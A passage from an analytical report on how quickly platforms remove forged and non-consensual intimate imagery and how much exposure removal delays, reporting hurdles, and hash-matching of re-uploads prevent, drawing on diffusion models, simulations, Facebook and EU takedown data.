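| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 5.6 | 72% |

In an article on the media-law blog Inforrm, Rizoiu and Schneider describe this as breaking the word-of-mouth cycle. They advise people who flag harmful content to focus on posts with an n* above 0.8, for which they expect removal to prevent more than half of the harm. At the 24-hour delay they studied, preventing half of the harm at an n* of 0.8 requires a half-life of about 26 minutes, which is close to the mean for their two topics. With the climate example's half-life of 7.48 minutes, n* would have to be about 0.88.

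The advice is harder to follow for a new forged picture. Rizoiu and Schneider propose estimating a post's n* from earlier discussions of the same topic, but a picture of a private person has no earlier discussion. A platform could watch the first reshares instead. Zhao and colleagues predicted the final number of retweets for reasonably popular tweets with an error of 25% after ten minutes and 15% after an hour. In the climate example, removing the post after an hour instead of ten minutes lowers the share prevented from 58% to 47%. A platform has no reason to keep synthetic intimate imagery once it has identified it, so a forecast is useful mainly for deciding which reports to read first.

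A forged picture can also have an n* above 1 for a time. Zhao and colleagues allowed the contagiousness of a tweet to change as it spread, and described cascades that go through an explosive phase in which their final size is unpredictable. The formula for the share prevented doesn't apply in that phase, but the formula for n*_D still gives a deadline for removal. If n* is 1.2 and attention fades as in the climate example, removing every copy within about 11 hours of its appearance brings n*_D below 1, and the cascade dies out. The deadline falls to 40 minutes if n* is 1.5, and to one half-life, or seven and a half minutes, if n* is 2. Similarly, contact tracing can end an outbreak only if it is fast enough to keep each case from infecting more than one other person.

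### What the model assumes about removal

Schneider and Rizoiu assume that the platform also removes every harmful offspring, each one D minutes after its own posting. If the platform removes the first post after 24 hours but leaves its offspring up, the share prevented in the climate example falls from 29% to 10%. The advantage for contagious content also mostly disappears, because removing the first post alone after 24 hours prevents at most 13.6% of any cascade, however high n* is.

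The assumption is too pessimistic for ordinary reshares of an intimate image. On X, these disappear with the original, so one removal stops the whole cascade. A reshare made an hour before the original comes down lasts only an hour, whereas the model gives it a full day to attract more reshares. The share prevented would therefore be above 29%. The assumption is too optimistic for re-uploads, which stay up after the original comes down, unless someone finds each copy as quickly as the first.

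They chose 24 hours based on their reading of the European Union's Digital Services Act. Truong and colleagues point out that the Act sets no deadline in hours and requires platforms to act "expeditiously". The model works for any delay, so the results don't depend on that reading.

### How far the results carry over to intimate imagery

The most obvious gap is that the data come from two political arguments on Twitter in 2022. The model's events are tweets with a particular hashtag, and many are new contributions to a debate rather than reshares of one item. Someone who posts under #climatescam may be reacting to the weather or a newspaper. The chain of cause and effect is often simpler for a forged picture, because a person must get the file from somewhere before sharing it.

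Schneider and Rizoiu also assume that harmful and harmless tweets on a topic spread alike, and they acknowledge that some offspring of a harmful tweet are harmless. That limitation matters less for intimate imagery, since every reshare of the picture repeats the harm. But there is no good reason to expect intimate imagery to have the same n* or to fade in the same way. Fear of prosecution might lower n*, gossip might raise it, and searches for the person's name might lengthen the tail.

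The model counts posts, while the harm to the person depicted depends more on views. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models viewing and sharing in two stages, first drawing the posts each user sees and then modelling which ones the user retweets. Schneider and Rizoiu's formula has only the second stage. It gives a removed post the same weight as one that stays up, although removal cuts off part of the post's own audience. It also includes the original post in both totals, so even instant removal would score only 75% in the climate example.

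A rough correction assumes that views fade at the same rate as reshares, so every view is equally likely to lead to a reshare. With removal after 24 hours, each post then receives about 86% of the views it would otherwise have had. The cascade has 2.84 posts instead of 4, so total exposure is 2.84 × 0.86, or about 2.45 full audiences instead of 4. Exposure therefore falls by 39%, while the number of posts falls by 29%. For removal after ten minutes, the same correction raises the reduction from 58% to 78%. If people go on viewing a picture for longer than they go on sharing it, as YouTube audiences do, late removal prevents even more exposure.

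The model also leaves out recommendation feeds. In a Hawkes process a post's influence always fades, but a feed can show an old post to a new audience. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) compares six ways of choosing posts in a simulation and finds that this choice affects visibility more than anything else. It also finds that early popularity remained an advantage when posts stayed available for longer. A forged picture that is popular in its first hour could therefore keep its audience on a platform that promotes popular posts, but lose it quickly on one that shows the newest posts first. Truong and colleagues simulated posts moving through individual users' feeds and estimated that removing posts after a day on average reduces exposure by about 60%, although they too left out recommendations from accounts that a user does not follow.

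The size of the audience can matter as much as the feed. The basic Hawkes process has no limit on the number of people who might share something. *SIR-Hawkes*, by Rizoiu and colleagues, modifies the process so that the rate of new posts falls as potential sharers run out. If 30 pupils might forward a picture and 15 have already done so, each post triggers others at half the original rate. A school that acts at that point prevents less further sharing than the basic process predicts, because half of the potential sharers have already sent the picture.

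## What share of exposure does removal prevent in simulations and in platform data?

In a simulated social network, removing illegal posts after an average of one day prevents about 60% of their views. Two studies of real removals on Facebook, most of which probably happened within a day or so, estimated that removal prevented only 21–30% of the posts' engagement. Much of the gap arises because the simulated posts spread more slowly than real ones.

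### A simulated network with illegal posts

*Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their audit of takedown delays, used an agent-based simulation, a program in which each simulated account follows a few simple rules. The follower connections came from real Twitter data on people who had posted links to news articles. Truong and colleagues kept a densely connected core of 10,006 accounts and removed connections until each account had about 180 followers on average.

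In each step of the program, an active agent either posts something new or reshares a post from its feed, and the result appears in its followers' feeds. Agents are more likely to reshare a post if it is appealing, recent or already popular. The researchers set each agent's activity level using 81.6 million posts from nine days on Twitter in January 2023, so most agents post rarely and a few post very often, as on Twitter.

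The simulation builds on a model of manipulation by fake accounts from *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019). In that model, each feed holds a limited number of posts, and new posts push out old ones. A post that nobody reshares therefore disappears from feeds even without moderation.

About 1% of the simulated posts are illegal. One account in ten is "high-risk", and about 9% of the posts from these accounts are illegal, compared with about 0.1% from the others. The program treats all illegal content alike, so a pirated film and a terrorist video spread in the same way, and both are as appealing as a legal post.

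In each step, the platform has the same chance of removing any illegal post that is still up. If the mean delay is T, the share of posts still up after a time t is

e^(−t/T)

When removal takes 24 hours on average, 22% of illegal posts are removed within six hours and half within about 17 hours, but 14% are still up after two days. A removed post disappears from every feed at once, including feeds that received it through a reshare.

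Truong and colleagues ran the simulation 70 times without removal and 70 times for each delay they tested, and compared the averages.

| Mean delay | Effect of removal |
|---|---|
| Under 9 hours | Prevalence, reach and views all fall by about 95–100% |
| 1 day | Reach and views fall by about 60% |
| Beyond 46 days | Negligible effect on prevalence |

Late removal reduces prevalence, here the share of feeds taken up by illegal posts, more than it reduces views, because the platform can clear a post from feeds but can't undo earlier views. Most delays that Truong and colleagues measured on real platforms were long enough to fall in the lower part of this table.

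Their measure of reach is the number of accounts that see any illegal post. For a woman whose forged picture is one of those posts, the number of people who see that picture matters. The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a user would see five illegal posts, and removal gives each a 60% chance of disappearing before the user sees it. The chance that the user sees none of them is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, although each post has lost 60% of its audience. The figure for views is therefore safer to apply to a single image.

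The researchers also varied the number of high-risk accounts, the amount of illegal content and the shape of the network, and found no significant difference in the results. But they ran these checks only for median delays of two and eight days, and compared only prevalence. The checks do not cover how removal within a day affects views, the result that matters most to a platform trying to act quickly.

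The simulation also assumes a constant chance of removal, which fits real removal times reasonably well for short delays but poorly for long ones. Truong and colleagues suggest that old posts attract fewer reports because they have fewer viewers. If platforms remove widely seen posts sooner than obscure ones, removal with a given average delay prevents more views than the simulation implies. The opposite could hold in forums whose members enjoy forged nudes, where an image may draw thousands of views and no reports.

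### Why the simulation can't distinguish hours

Truong and colleagues do not state how long a step lasts, but their method implies one day. They measured activity in posts per day, so an agent whose real counterpart posts once every five days has a one-in-five chance of posting in each step. They also give the mean delay in days. In the appendix to the February 2026 revision, for example, a mean delay of 2.89 days corresponds to a median of two days.

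If a step is one day and the mean delay, T, is in days, the platform's chance of removing a post in any one step is 1 − e^(−1/T). This is 63% for a mean delay of one day and 93% for nine hours, close to the 60% and 95% reductions in the results. The simulated benefit of fast removal therefore seems to be little more than the chance that the platform removes a post in its first step, before it has spread much.

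An ordinary post on X gets nearly half of its first-day views within an hour. If removal times vary as they do in the simulation but views follow the curve for an ordinary tweet, a mean delay of nine hours prevents only about 27% of a post's first-day views, and a mean delay of one day prevents about 14%. These figures leave out reshares and later views, both of which would raise the benefit. The Hawkes model includes reshares and, with the values from the climate example, gives a 52% reduction in views for a mean delay of nine hours, still far below 95%.

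Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, later adapted the same simulator to match about 820,000 Italian posts and reshares about COVID-19 vaccines. Among real posts that someone reshared, the median time to the first reshare was about six minutes. In the simulation it was 4.9 hours, because agents take turns and cannot react to one another immediately. Verdolotti and colleagues point out that this delay doesn't affect their own results, which use daily totals over four months. It does matter when comparing the effect of removing a picture after one hour with that of removing it after nine hours.

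Truong and colleagues cite a misinformation model by Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2022) in which removal loses effectiveness much faster with delay. Removal within 30 minutes lowers prevalence by 93.8%, while a four-hour delay lowers it by only 55.6%. The simulation by Truong and colleagues is therefore more useful for comparing days with weeks than for comparing hours, and the 95% figure is almost certainly too high for a platform as fast as X.

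### Prevented dissemination on Facebook

Researchers can also estimate how much further posts would have spread if a platform hadn't removed them. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) call this "prevented dissemination". They predict a post's total engagement, subtract the engagement it had when it was removed, and express the difference as a share of the predicted total. For example, if a post had 300 likes, comments and shares when Facebook removed it and the model predicts that it would have reached 400, removal prevented 25% of the predicted engagement.

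Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* describes a study of more than 2.6 million public posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian from 17,504 Facebook pages of news and entertainment providers. From 17 June to 1 August 2023, the team checked English pages every six hours and the others every two hours. About 16,000 posts disappeared during that time, or between 0.2% and 0.7% depending on the language. Most of them were spam.

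Edelson and colleagues estimate that these removals prevented 24–30% of the posts' predicted engagement, so the posts had already collected 70–76% of it when they came down. Facebook posts took a median of three hours to reach half of their engagement, and 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours. If engagement grows logarithmically between those two points, a post has about 75% of its total after 24 hours. Facebook's removals therefore prevented roughly as much engagement as removing every post after 24 hours would have.

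Edelson told Northeastern University that the problem is the mismatch between slow moderation and a fast feed, and that neither is necessarily a problem on its own. By this reasoning, a one-day delay could be tolerable on a platform where posts take weeks to reach their audience.

#### How reliable are the predictions?

The method comes from *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, the study of American news publishers' Facebook pages around the Capitol riot of January 2021. The researchers predicted how much more engagement a removed post would have gained by averaging the later engagement of surviving posts from the same page, with separate predictions for viral posts.

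Researchers tested the method by pretending to delete 10,000 posts that had stayed up. Predictions for individual posts were about 90% accurate for ordinary posts and 84% for viral ones. Across all posts, the errors partly cancelled out, leaving a net error of 3.2% for ordinary posts and 4.5% for viral ones.

The study estimates that removal prevented 21.2% of engagement with 3,843 posts that disappeared in the three weeks before the riot. A small percentage error in the predicted total engagement causes a larger percentage error in this estimate, because the prevented part is only about a fifth of the total. If the predicted total were 3.2% too high or too low, the true figure would be about 19% or 24%, respectively.

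The test can't show whether removed posts resemble those left up. A page's most inflammatory post may be both the most likely to break Facebook's rules and the most likely to spread, in which case the average of the page's other posts would underestimate how far that post would have spread.

The researchers had data from only one check a day, which introduces two further errors that work in opposite directions. A post last seen after 21 hours, the median, could have stayed up for nearly another day, so removal looks more effective than it was. But daily checks could miss a post that Facebook removed within a few hours, and would always miss one that it blocked before publication, so moderation as a whole looks less effective. Edelson and colleagues' more frequent checks reduce both errors, although they still can't count posts that Facebook blocked in advance.

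Only 61 of the 3,843 removed posts were viral, but removing them accounted for about 44% of the prevented engagement. Removing a viral post prevented about 7,300 engagements on average, compared with 151 for an ordinary one. Facebook nevertheless took longer to remove the viral posts.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | When posts come down | What it counts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
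| Hawkes model, nationalist hashtags | Exactly 24 hours | Posts | 13% |
| *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* | Median 21 hours, up to a day too low | Engagement | 21% |
| Edelson and colleagues | When Facebook removed them | Engagement | 24–30% |
| Hawkes model, climate hashtag | Exactly 24 hours | Posts | 29% |
| Truong and colleagues | Mean of 24 hours | Views and reach | About 60% |

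In *Can human moderators ever really rein in harmful online content?*, Rizoiu and Schneider (2023) give a more favourable summary of their Hawkes results than the table does, a reduction of "up to 50%" after 24 hours. That figure is for content that spreads unusually well, while the table gives typical values for their two topics.

Removing posts after delays that average 24 hours is more effective than removing every post at exactly 24 hours. Posts removed early lose much of their audience, while those left up for days gain little extra, because most people who were going to see them already have. In the climate example, varying the delay in this way raises the share of posts prevented from 29% to 33%. Counting views instead of posts raises the share to 44%. Together, these two differences account for about half of the gap between 29% and 60%.

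The simulation's daily steps probably account for much of the rest. The treatment of reshares also matters, because one removal in the simulation clears every reshare at once, while in the Hawkes model each reshare stays up for its own 24 hours.

The Facebook figures are lower partly because news loses its audience quickly. In the days after 12 January 2021, Facebook removed many older posts, some of them from around the day of the riot. Removals more than 30 hours after posting prevented only 0.6% of the predicted engagement. In the Hawkes model of the climate hashtag, removal after a week would still prevent 20% of posts. The slow fade in that model describes news on Facebook poorly, because few people comment on last week's news story, while a hashtag can stay in use for months.

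Engagement also leaves out part of the benefit, because each share counts once, however many people see the post through it. If removing a post also removes its reshares, the platform prevents those later views too, and exposure falls by more than 24–30%.

Predictions of this kind assume that everyone else would have behaved the same way after the removal. Verdolotti and colleagues tested that assumption for account bans by comparing bans inside a running simulation with deleting the same accounts' posts from a finished one. In the running simulation, other users reshared more low-quality posts from elsewhere, which cancelled about a fifth of the expected benefit for the most effective way of choosing which accounts to ban. That loss matters to a platform that wants less misinformation overall, but it matters less to the woman in a forged picture unless people share another copy of it instead.

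For a picture that spreads mainly through a fast public feed, removal after about a day is more likely to reduce exposure by 25% to 45% than by 60%. The lower figure is consistent with the Facebook data, and the upper one comes from the Hawkes model when views are counted and removal times vary. Both figures are based on the assumption that the picture spreads like news or political argument.

### What would change for intimate imagery

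None of these studies measured the spread of intimate images. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the appeal of illegal content varies widely, and that delay would do more damage than they estimate if people found illegal content more appealing than legal content. A sexual picture of someone the viewers know may well be more appealing. In the Hawkes model, when a picture spreads more readily, removal prevents a larger share of the posts, but more posts also appear despite removal, which leaves the victim worse off.

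Fear of prosecution would instead reduce the share of exposure that removal prevents. The simulated agents reshare illegal posts as readily as legal ones, but a real user may hesitate to repost a forged nude under their own name. If almost nobody reshares the picture, removal can prevent only later views of the original post, and on X few of those remain after a day. But people who are afraid to repost or "like" the picture may still open it, so engagement could be a poor measure of how many people have seen it.

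People may also send a picture to friends privately, and none of the estimates includes private messages. If half of a picture's exposure takes place in group chats that the platform can't reach, a removal that prevents 60% of the public views prevents only 30% of the total. The true benefit would be somewhat higher, because fewer people have had the chance to save a picture that comes down early. The first hours therefore matter more than they do in any of the models.

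The prediction method would also be harder to use, because someone who opens an account to post one forged picture leaves no other posts to compare it with. A platform could compare the picture with similar ones from other accounts, but only if it had kept data on how those spread before it removed them.

Search would make late removal more valuable than it is in the simulation. A simulated post can reach people only through their feeds, and after 46 days it has usually dropped out of them even if the platform does nothing. On a real site, a picture can still appear when someone searches for the victim's name. If 80% of its views came from feeds in the first week and 20% from searches over the following years, removing it after 46 days would prevent nearly a fifth of them.

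## How long do platforms take to remove intimate imagery?

Most large platforms report that they usually act within a day of receiving a complaint, but by then an image has often been online for days or weeks. The intimate images that TikTok recorded as illegal in 2024 had been online for a mean of about six days when it removed them. Removal can also depend on which form the victim fills in. In a test by Qiwei and colleagues, X removed forged nudes within 25 hours when they were reported as copyright violations, but every one reported as non-consensual nudity was still up three weeks later.

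These figures all date from before May 2026, when the 48-hour deadline in US law took effect.

### Two ways to report the same picture on X

In a 2024 test, Qiwei and colleagues generated five nude pictures and posted each one on X from ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts. They tagged the posts "#porn", "#hot" and "#xxx" but wrote no captions. Writing as the woman in the picture, they then reported 25 posts through X's copyright form, saying that she owned the photo, and the other 25 through its form for non-consensual nudity, saying that the photo showed her.

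| | Reported as copyright violation | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 25 | 25 |
| Time online before the report | 17–19 days | 10–12 days |
| Removed within 21 days of the report | 25 | 0 |
| Mean time from report to removal | 20.3 hours | – |
| Mean views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |

The fastest removal took about 13 hours. X removed all the reported copies of a picture within minutes of one another, so the 25 removals probably represent only five decisions, and the mean of 20.3 hours is only a rough guide. The evidence for a difference between the two reporting forms is much stronger. If the form made no difference, five removals out of five with one form and none out of five with the other would occur less than once in a hundred tests.

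Qiwei and colleagues attribute the difference to the law. US copyright law obliges platforms to act promptly on a valid notice, whereas in 2024 only X's own policy covered non-consensual nudity. "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies," the lead author told the University of Michigan, as Hindi (2026) reports in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*

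That explanation is plausible, but the forms also differed in other ways. The nudity form asked for official identification, while the copyright form asked for a street address, a link to the original picture and a legal declaration. X never responded to the nudity reports, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it rejected them or never looked at them. However, when the researchers sent a very short copyright notice before the main test, X asked them for more information.

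Copyright complaints are the faster route to removal, but a poor one for most victims of forgery. These victims rarely own the copyright, and X gives the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the picture, who may be the abuser.

The posts came from new accounts with about 34 followers each. Over three weeks, they averaged eight views and got no likes, reposts or comments. The test therefore can't show how X treats a viral post, which thousands of people may report at once, as Taylor Swift's fans did. It is closer to someone posting a forged picture of a classmate from an ordinary account. All five pictures showed young white women, and X might handle reports from other people differently.

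X also left all 50 pictures up until the researchers reported them. Since X allows consensual pornography, a nude picture with pornographic hashtags would not have appeared to break its rules.

### Copyright notices to Google and smaller websites

Many intimate images are on sites much smaller than X. For *A Law of One's Own*, Qiwei and colleagues found 1,564 copyright notices from the summer of 2024 about intimate images in Lumen, an archive of takedown requests at Harvard University. The notices listed 70,502 web addresses. Every day for four weeks, the researchers checked whether each page was still up and whether Google Search still listed it.

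The researchers estimate that only 4% of the pages came down within 48 hours of the notice and that 53% were still up after 61 days. The 61-day figure is an estimate because the monitoring lasted only four weeks. Some notices were already four weeks old when monitoring began, so the researchers could combine removal rates for newer and older notices. For example, if 80% of pages stay up through the first month after notice, and 70% of pages still up at that point stay up through the second, about 56% stay up for both months.

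The 4% is not the share of websites that obeyed a request, because Qiwei and colleagues have no record of whether the small sites ever received one. Platforms such as Google send the notices they receive to Lumen, but small websites generally do not. Some people write to the website and Google at the same time, while others turn to Google only after the website has refused. A site that nobody contacted therefore looks slow, and a site that ignored a complaint for a month before Google received one looks faster than it was.

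Google was quicker than the websites. It took a median of 11.37 days to delist a page (remove it from search results), and it delisted 10.32% of pages within 48 hours. These figures come from the results section of the paper by Qiwei and colleagues. Their abstract gives the median as 11.7 days, and their introduction gives the share delisted within 48 hours as 11.7%, but both are probably mistakes, since neither matches the results.

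The median also hides a large difference between two groups. Most notices came from performers or their agents, who wanted to stop others from copying material they sell on sites such as OnlyFans. Only 50 concerned private images, such as those an ex-partner had leaked.

| | Commercial images | Private images |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 1,514 | 50 |
| Web addresses | 67,019 | 3,483 |
| Delisted by Google within a week | 31% | 87% |
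| Still up on the website | 53% after 61 days | 39% after 50 days |

Google delisted 58% of the pages with private images within three days, so the median for this group was under three days. The overall median of more than 11 days mainly reflects performers' notices, which contained 95% of the web addresses.

The figures for private images are less certain because they come from few notices. Between the fifth and sixth days, the share of pages with these images that were still up fell from 95% to 64%. This steep drop suggests that a few websites each took down many pages at once.

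Delisting can help a lot even after several days, because a picture that people find mainly by searching probably gathers views slowly. But delisting doesn't affect people who go straight to the website, and some of these sites have large audiences. Qiwei and colleagues identified 13 sites that stood out for the number of notices and the number of addresses in them. All but one ranked outside the 2,500 most popular adult sites, yet they had between 1.6 million and 55 million visitors a month. Ten of the 13 offered a way to request removal, though the requests may go unread.

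Only a few of the notices concerned deepfakes. Victims of deepfakes can instead use Google's own removal form, which has an option for content that falsely shows a person in a sexual act. The study did not measure how quickly Google acts on that form. The finding about the websites applies best to deepfakes, because a site that leaves authentic pictures up for months has little reason to remove forged ones sooner.

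### Delays in the EU's database

Neither study by Qiwei and colleagues measured how long real victims' images stayed online after posting. The best public source for that is a database that the European Union set up under its Digital Services Act. Platforms submit a record of each moderation decision, including the dates of the post and the action. Truong and colleagues collected the 2024 records in which five platforms gave illegal content as their reason for acting.

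They then fitted the curve used in their simulation, which assumes that the chance of removal stays the same over time for any post still up. The medians below come from this curve, on which half of the posts are gone after about 69% of the mean delay.

| Platform | Records | Fitted mean delay | Median on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 4 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 21 days |
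| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 60 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 94 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 198 days |

These figures cover every kind of illegal content, from pirated films to terrorism. On YouTube, 92% of the records concern copyright, so the mean of 286 days is a poor guide to how long intimate imagery stays up. Only TikTok's records give a separate figure for intimate imagery. The fitted mean for its 12,271 cases was six days, the same as for TikTok's illegal content as a whole. Truong and colleagues do not separate forged pictures from authentic ones.

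TikTok's records offer little evidence that having to judge consent makes intimate images slower to remove than other content. The mean delay was six days for intimate images and five for child sexual abuse material, which requires no such judgement. Fraud took 54 days and content classed as child endangerment took one. The comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that much of the delay for intimate images comes from finding them rather than deciding what to do about them.

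#### The long tail

The mean removal time can be much longer than the typical one. If a platform removes 99 pictures after one day and the hundredth after two years, the median is one day, but the mean is more than eight days.

The real records have a heavy tail, meaning more posts stay up for a very long time than the fitted curve predicts, so Truong and colleagues call their mean removal times optimistic. If the chance of removal were the same every day, a picture that had already been on TikTok for a month would come down after six more days on average, just like a new one. With a heavy tail, the wait is likely to be longer, perhaps because moderators have already looked at the picture and left it up.

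The database also leaves out pictures that no platform ever removed, but it includes old posts removed in 2024. YouTube's mean delay for privacy violations was 2,362 days, or more than six years, which would be impossible if the records covered only recent videos.

#### What platforms choose to record

The platforms write these records themselves, and outsiders can't check them against the posts. Truong and colleagues left out X because of suspicious patterns in its data. They also discarded 2,949 TikTok records with a post date of 1 January 2000, long before TikTok existed.

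A more serious problem is that in more than 99% of removals, platforms say only that the content broke their own terms, not that it was illegal. A platform that bans nudity can remove a fake nude image under that ban without considering the law, and the image is then missing from the data that Truong and colleagues used. Such removals may well be faster because they require no judgement about consent, so the six-day mean may come from the harder cases.

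If TikTok's figure is roughly right, its removals come too late to prevent most early views. If removal times vary around a mean of six days, as in the fitted curve, and views arrive as they do for an ordinary tweet, removal prevents only about 3% of the first day's views. The Hawkes model is more favourable. With the values from the climate example, a mean delay of six days reduces total views by about 32%, compared with 44% for a mean of one day. TikTok's audience may behave differently from Twitter's.

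### Most of the delay comes before the report

According to Truong and colleagues, most platforms' transparency reports for 2024 give a median time of less than 24 hours between a notice and the platform's action. In national reports for Germany and Austria in 2022, platforms reported removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours. Yet the EU records show posts staying up for weeks or months. Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or reports the content.

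The two sets of figures don't cover the same posts, so one delay can't simply be subtracted from the other. The transparency reports don't separate out illegal content, and a median doesn't show how long the slowest half of cases took. But these differences can't easily explain such a large gap. On the fitted curve for TikTok, half of the intimate images were still up after about four days. If TikTok typically acted within a day of a notice, about three of those four days passed before it received one.

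Jasmine, whom the BBC interviewed for *Revenge porn victim 'constantly paranoid' after topless images shared online*, learned from a close friend's message that her pictures were on several websites. She did not know how long they had been there.

Victims of forgery may take even longer to find out, because someone who never took or sent a nude picture has no reason to look for one. Mortimer, in the *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, counts only 63 reports of synthetic images in a year when the British helpline handled 4,390 direct contacts, but she believes the true number is much higher. People who make forgeries often want approval from their peers or compete to produce the "best" picture, so they may share it where the victim will never see it, whereas a blackmailer has to tell the victim about the pictures.

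Even after a victim discovers the images, reporting them can take time. The helpline's staff found that 60% of enquiries to their service and a sister service came in the evening or at weekends, when nobody was there to answer. They introduced a chatbot in 2022 partly for this reason. The women whose images the helpline reported in 2025 had more than ten images each on average, often across several sites. A victim acting alone would have to find and report each one.

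Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, warn that a victim who searches for her own pictures may make them more visible, because search engines and recommendation systems can treat her clicks as a sign of interest. An abusive partner who has put spyware on her phone may also see her searches.

A faster response from the platform therefore has a limited effect unless the report also comes early. Suppose a forged picture gains views like an ordinary tweet, and a friend sees it soon enough for the victim to report it two hours after it is posted.

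| Time of the report | Time from report to removal | First-day views prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours after posting | None | 43% |
| 2 hours after posting | 1 hour | 36% |
| 2 hours after posting | 24 hours | 0% |
| 3 days after posting | None | 0% |

After a report on the third day, even an instant response can prevent only later views, such as those from searches.

### Reporting since May 2026

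The US deadline runs from a valid request, so a reporting form that is hard to find can delay removal further. Indicator, a news site about digital deception, looked for forms at 16 apps and platforms between 12 May 2026 and 19 May, when the deadline took effect. It found some way to report synthetic intimate images at all of them except Apple. Apple's App Store let users report an app for pornography but had no specific option for such images.

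Some of the forms were hard to reach. Bluesky put its option under "Adult content", and only people with an account could use it. TikTok had an online form for explicit deepfakes, but Indicator couldn't find a matching option in the app. A victim who searches online for help may first see ads for paid removal services, according to a Cornell Tech student's review cited by Indicator.

Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting steps on seven platforms between February and May 2026. They found that the forms were often unclear and burdensome, and that the platforms used different definitions. Meta accepts a report from the person depicted as enough to show that she did not consent. Google requires that the image show her nude or in an intimate situation, that she did not agree to its publication, and that she is not being paid for it. X still described non-consensual images as pictures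 that were, or appear to have been, "taken" without consent, wording poorly suited to images generated by software.

Most of the seven platforms also keep a reported picture visible while they review it. Harlan and colleagues would prefer platforms to take it down as soon as the reporter declares that it shows her without her consent, and to restore it if the claim proves false. This would cut the notice-to-removal time to almost nothing but would cause some wrongful removals. They also criticise platforms that remove reported content only from the reporter's view, where a victim may believe the picture is gone while everyone else can still see it.

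A 2024 test of X's nudity form found that a working form doesn't guarantee removal. Repeating that test now would show whether the new law has made nudity reports as effective as copyright notices. Indicator and Harlan et al. examined forms and procedures but did not time removals.

Complaints to the regulator are another possible source of evidence. On 19 May the FTC opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore a valid request or provide no way to make one. In September it published a reminder, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), for people still waiting after 48 hours. A count of these complaints would help identify the worst platforms, but it would leave out victims who never found their pictures or gave up before complaining.

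The helpline's staff reported 20,841 images for people who first contacted it in 2025, and another 4,165 for older cases. More than 94% had come down by the time Mortimer wrote the annual report in 2026, but she doesn't say how long removal took, so some could have come down in an hour and others after a year. The staff know where to send a request and what to write, so a victim acting alone might have less success.

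Large platforms' figures also leave out many of the places where intimate images appear. In the helpline's records, general pornography sites accounted for 26.8% of the places where clients' images had appeared, private channels such as email and direct messages for 19.6%, and X for 6.2%.

The US law doesn't require platforms to publish how quickly they act. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* (2026) urges them to voluntarily publish the number of requests they receive, the share they reject and their average time to removal by the end of 2026. It predicts that a platform will probably publish its average only if that average is under 48 hours. The published figures would then make the industry look faster than it is.

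To capture the days before a request as well, Truong and colleagues propose that platforms add the date of detection or notice, and simple audience measures such as views, to each record in the EU database. Researchers could then separate the time it takes to find an image from the time it takes to act on a report, and see how many people viewed the image before it was removed.

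## How do re-uploads change the total, and how much can hash matching stop?

If each upload of a picture leads to 0.8 re-uploads on average, the picture gets five times the views of its first upload. Blocking half of the re-uploads would cut total views by two-thirds, while removing every upload fast enough to halve its views would cut the total by half. Platforms block re-uploads by hash matching, which compares a short code computed from each new picture with a list of codes for known abusive images. In the best-counted case, the video of the 2019 Christchurch shootings, Facebook blocked at upload about 80% of the copies it found, but roughly 300,000 others appeared.

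### A multiplier for re-uploads

Suppose that each upload of a forged picture gathers V views before the platform removes it, including views of its reshares, and leads to m re-uploads on average. The first upload brings V views, its re-uploads bring mV, the re-uploads of those bring m²V, and so on. For m below 1, the total is

V + mV + m²V + … = V/(1 − m)

This is the same sum as for reshares in a branching process, with m in place of n*, but someone has to find and remove each re-upload separately.

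If hash matching blocks a share h of the re-uploads, only m(1 − h) of them per upload get through, and the total becomes

V/(1 − m(1 − h))

The table uses an m of 0.8, a value invented for illustration.

| What the platform does | Total views | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Removes each upload at its usual speed, without matching | 5V | – |
| Removes each upload sooner, which halves its views | 2.5V | 50% |
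| Blocks 50% of re-uploads | 1.67V | 67% |
| Blocks 90% of re-uploads | 1.09V | 78% |

Blocking 50% of re-uploads provides most of the benefit, saving 3.33V. Raising the share to 90% saves only another 0.58V. Even perfect matching would leave V, because the first upload's hash is not yet on the list.

When m is above 1, the total keeps growing until people lose interest. Matching stops the growth only if it brings m(1 − h) below 1, which requires

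h > 1 − 1/m

A platform must therefore block more than a third of re-uploads if m is 1.5, more than half if m is 2, and more than 80% if m is 5. Blocking only slightly more than the minimum still leaves a large total. For example, if m is 2 and matching blocks 60%, each upload leads to 0.8 successful re-uploads and the total is 5V.

The formula gives every copy the same number of views as the first upload, which is often wrong. The most-viewed post of the forged Taylor Swift pictures drew tens of millions of views, while the copies one reporter found were drawing tens of thousands. With an m of 0.8, a picture has four re-uploads on average. If each gets a tenth of the first upload's views, the total is 1.4V, and perfect matching can avoid only 29% of it. Matching helps most when the copies together draw far more views than the original.

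### Delay adds copies

The longer a picture stays up, the more people see it and save a copy they can re-upload, so delay probably raises m as well as V. In the simplest case, a fixed proportion of viewers re-upload the picture, so halving the views of each upload also halves m, from 0.8 to 0.4. The total then falls from 5V to 0.5V/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83V. In this case, faster removal alone reduces the total more than blocking 90% of re-uploads at the old speed would.

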